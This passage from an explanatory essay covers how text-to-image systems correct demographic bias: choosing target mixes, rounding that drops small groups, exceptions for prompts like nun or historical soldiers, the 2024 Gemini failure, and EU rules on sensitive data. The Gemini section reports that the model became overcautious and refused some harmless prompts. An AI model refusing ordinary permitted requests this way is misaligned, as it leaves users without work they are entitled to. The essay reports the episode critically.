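Here p is the generated mix, q is the target and H is entropy, with logarithms to base 2. When the prompts asked for demographic details, the models' overall distances were between 0.51 and 0.61. For the same characters, replacing the population target with equal shares changed the distance for a given place and role by an average of 0.28 to 0.36, depending on the model. Changing the target can therefore affect a bias measurement about as much as changing the output from an even gender split to all women, which raises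 the distance from an even target from 0 to 0.31.

### Hidden defaults

Nizam and Davis make the target visible by letting the user choose it, for example equal shares, American statistics or worldwide statistics. If the choice requires statistics, a language model looks them up and returns percentages, sources and a confidence value. In their example for doctors, it returns 55.2% white, 19.7% Asian, 5.8% Black and 19.3% other, with a confidence of 0.82. The confidence value comes from the language model itself, so it isn't independent evidence that the figures are right.

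For prompts without known statistics, such as "a happy person", the system uses equal shares of six skin types. Users who ask for "demographically neutral" pictures get the same default unless they change it. Equal shares are as specific a target as any other, although the label suggests that there is no target. A fully automatic system also needs a default like this, and users may never see it.

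Rounding can exclude small groups. The system multiplies each group's share by the number of pictures and rounds the result. For eight pictures, a share of 5.8% comes to 0.46 of a picture, which rounds to zero. A user who always generated eight doctors at a time with this target would never see a Black doctor. If the system instead picked each picture's group at random according to the target shares, Black doctors would appear in about 6% of pictures over time.

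### Four hard prompts

Strong associations can have very different origins, as four prompts show.

| Prompt | Likely association | Main origin | Reasonable correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A nurse | Women | The present workforce, which models exaggerate | Gender, toward a stated target |
| A nun | Women | The meaning of the word | Perhaps ethnicity or age, but not gender |
| A German soldier in 1943 | White men | History | Usually none |
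| A patient with sickle cell disease | Black people | Inherited risk | Depends on the purpose |

A similarity score measures how strongly a prompt leans toward a group, but not why it does. "Nun" could easily score higher than "nurse".

Few people would defend a set of nurses with no men, but it is harder to decide whether to aim for 13% men, as in the American workforce, or 50%. The 13% figure might suit a textbook on the health system, and 50% might suit a recruitment campaign.

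A system that always corrects the most skewed attribute would make a mistake on a prompt for a nun. Nuns are women, so gender would be completely skewed, and the system would choose the one attribute it should leave alone. Exempting the whole prompt isn't ideal either, because if every generated nun is white and elderly, someone might reasonably want to correct that. Exceptions therefore have to apply to a particular attribute of a particular prompt.

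The prompt about the German soldier doesn't mention gender or ethnicity, so a gate like EquiSteer's, which looks for stated attributes, could allow the correction. A list of exempt words wouldn't work well, because "soldier" needs an exception only when combined with certain places and dates. A good language model would probably recognize this case, so the choice could still be automated, but the system would then rely on the language model's knowledge of history instead of on similarity.

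Sickle cell disease is inherited, and most patients in the United States are Black, but it also affects people with family origins in the Middle East, India and the Mediterranean. A set of patients split equally among four ethnic groups would give medical students a poor idea of who is most at risk, while a set with only Black patients could lead them to overlook the disease in others. The right mix also depends on what the lesson is for. A lesson on how common a disease is should use the real proportions of patients, but a lesson on recognizing a rash needs plenty of examples on every skin tone, including those on which it is rare.

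### Gemini in February 2024

The best-known failure of a demographic correction happened in Google's Gemini app. Its image feature produced Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings, and apparently would not generate white people, according to Gizmodo's *Google says it got it wrong over its AI imagery* (2024). Google stopped the feature from generating people about three weeks after launching it.

Prabhakar Raghavan, then a senior vice president at Google, gave the company's explanation in a blog post, *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (Raghavan, 2024). He described two causes. Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people, but the tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range", which produced the historical errors. The model also became far more cautious over time than Google had intended, and refused some harmless prompts.

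Very little is known about the mechanism. In his post, Raghavan says the feature used an image model called Imagen 2 and that Google "tuned" it, but he doesn't explain whether this meant retraining a model, rewriting users' prompts, adding hidden instructions or something else. He doesn't mention embeddings, attribute directions or similarity scores, so the case isn't evidence that those methods failed.

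Any automatic correction needs a rule for when to apply. Raghavan distinguishes three kinds of request. Prompts for football players or someone walking a dog should usually produce a range of people. A prompt for "a Black teacher in a classroom" should produce exactly that, and prompts about people in particular cultural or historical settings should likewise produce what they describe. A gate that checks for stated attributes can handle the teacher prompt. Historical settings are much harder because the prompt doesn't state the relevant fact.

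### People whom the categories leave out

A system can only correct toward groups that have a direction. Embedding Arithmetic has no direction for Hispanic or Middle Eastern people because of errors in the classifier used for measurement, so it cannot correct toward either group.

This can leave the missing groups worse off than without a correction. Suppose 10% of a model's original pictures show Hispanic or Middle Eastern people. If the system steers every picture toward one of four other groups, and the steering always works, that share falls to zero, even though the result would be perfectly balanced when measured over those four groups.

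In an influential 2018 study of research on automatic gender recognition, Os Keyes found that most of it treated gender as binary, unchanging and visible in a person's body. Keyes argued that systems built on these assumptions are especially harmful to trans people. An attribute direction from "woman" to "man" has a similar limit, because its midpoint is only a mixture of the two embeddings and there is no reason to expect it to represent non-binary people.

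Adding a third group is possible in principle, but Friedrich and colleagues found that instructions containing "non-binary" worked unreliably in Stable Diffusion. They also had no classifier to check the results, and a non-binary person need not look any particular way.

Alex Hanna and colleagues argued in 2020 that fairness research too often treats race as a fixed property of individuals. Racial categories come from history and institutions and differ between countries. Four or five groups that make sense in the United States may miss the divisions that matter most elsewhere, such as caste in India.

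These criticisms also apply to hand-written tables, but whoever writes a table can add a row when someone objects, whereas users of an automatic system may not know which categories it contains.

### Reading a group from a face

Nizam and Davis don't use a classifier to infer people's race from their pictures, because appearance isn't a reliable guide to race. They use racial labels in the prompts, because official statistics use them, but measure only skin tone in the pictures. They can therefore show that a target changed the range of skin tones, but not that the pictures matched a racial target.

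That limit is sensible, but skin tone can't replace every other measurement. A set of pictures could have the right mix of skin tones and still leave out East Asian people.

When a picture shows an invented person, a classifier's label is at most a prediction of how viewers will see that person. That may be what matters, since a picture conveys a stereotype through what viewers see in it. Labels are much more troubling when the person is real. If a user uploads a selfie for editing and the system guesses the user's ethnicity to "correct" something, the guess can be wrong, and the user may never have agreed to it.

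### Misuse and record-keeping

The vector that adds men to images of nurses can also remove the few women from images of engineers. Friedrich and colleagues acknowledge that people could use Fair Diffusion to amplify a bias. For a single picture, the method adds little to what anyone can do by typing "a male engineer". The greater risk is that a company or government applies a hidden correction to everyone's prompts. Users would see their prompts unchanged and could easily mistake the result for the model's normal behaviour.

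Misuse is hard to detect from the proportions alone. Friedrich and colleagues suggest that an advertisement might deliberately overrepresent a group for a time to draw attention to discrimination. A mix far from the workforce shares could therefore be meant to promote equality or to exclude people, and one would need to know the purpose to tell which.

Another argument for automatic choice is that software can keep records, while a picture editor who chooses photographs by instinct leaves none. Nizam and Davis's system saves the original prompt, the user's chosen context, the percentages, the confidence value and the sources. An auditor can then check whether the pictures moved toward the declared target.

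This advantage depends on what the record contains. If it listed only the winning attribute, a reader couldn't tell that the system had picked age when the problem was gender. The record would also need the standardized scores of all the attributes, the target, the group drawn and the version of the directions. Someone would also have to count groups that the system wasn't trying to correct. Even a complete record wouldn't show whether the target was right, and Nizam and Davis accept that a user or a language model may choose a biased one.

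### What EU law covers

European law restricts some of the data that developers use to look for bias. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) generally bans the use of "special categories" of personal data, which include racial or ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation. Van Bekkum (2024) points out in *Using sensitive data to de-bias AI systems* that the list doesn't include gender or age, even though EU discrimination law protects both.

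Article 10(5) of the EU's 2024 AI Act created an exception that allowed providers of high-risk AI systems to use special categories of data when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. High-risk systems include many used in hiring, education and access to essential services. An ordinary image generator would usually not have qualified for the exception.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) deleted that article and put a broader exception in a new Article 4a, in force since July 27, 2026. The exception also covers organizations that use high-risk systems, and the providers and professional users of other AI systems and models. These added groups can use the exception only if the bias is likely to affect people's health or safety, harm their fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination. The article doesn't require them to look for bias.

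Anyone who relies on the exception must meet the same conditions as before:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymous data, can't do the job effectively.
- Technical limits restrict reuse of the data, and security measures protect it.
- Only authorized people have access, and no other party receives the data.
- The organization deletes the data once it has corrected the bias, or earlier if the retention period ends.
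- Its records explain why using the data was strictly necessary.

In January 2026, the EU's data protection authorities asked lawmakers to allow such uses only where strictly necessary and within clear limits, as the National Law Review reported. The digital rights network EDRi later criticized the final law in its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) for weakening or complicating the safeguards. The conditions for using the exception are almost unchanged, so the stronger objection is that many more organizations can now use it.

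Word-based directions seem to fall outside these rules. The annotated version of *Article 4a* on artificialintelligenceact.eu defines personal data as information about an identified or identifiable person. Words such as "woman" or "Black", and prompts such as "a photo of an old man", don't identify anybody, so computing a direction from them and comparing it with "a photo of a nurse" shouldn't require an exception. The same generally applies to pictures of invented people. Whether a company lawfully trained the text encoder on real people's photographs is a separate question.

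The rules become relevant when a system uses data about real people, such as photographs with ethnicity labels or saved prompts that reveal an identifiable user's ethnicity. Sorting people's faces into groups can also count as "biometric categorisation", and systems that do this can be high-risk. The marked-up law in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) defines the term as assigning natural persons to categories on the basis of their biometric data, with an exception for some minor features of other services.

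The condition about other data also gives developers a reason to try example words first. A company that wants to use real people's ethnicity to look for bias has to explain why words and generated pictures aren't enough. It could cite the known errors of word-based directions, but would need to show that those errors matter for the bias it is looking for.
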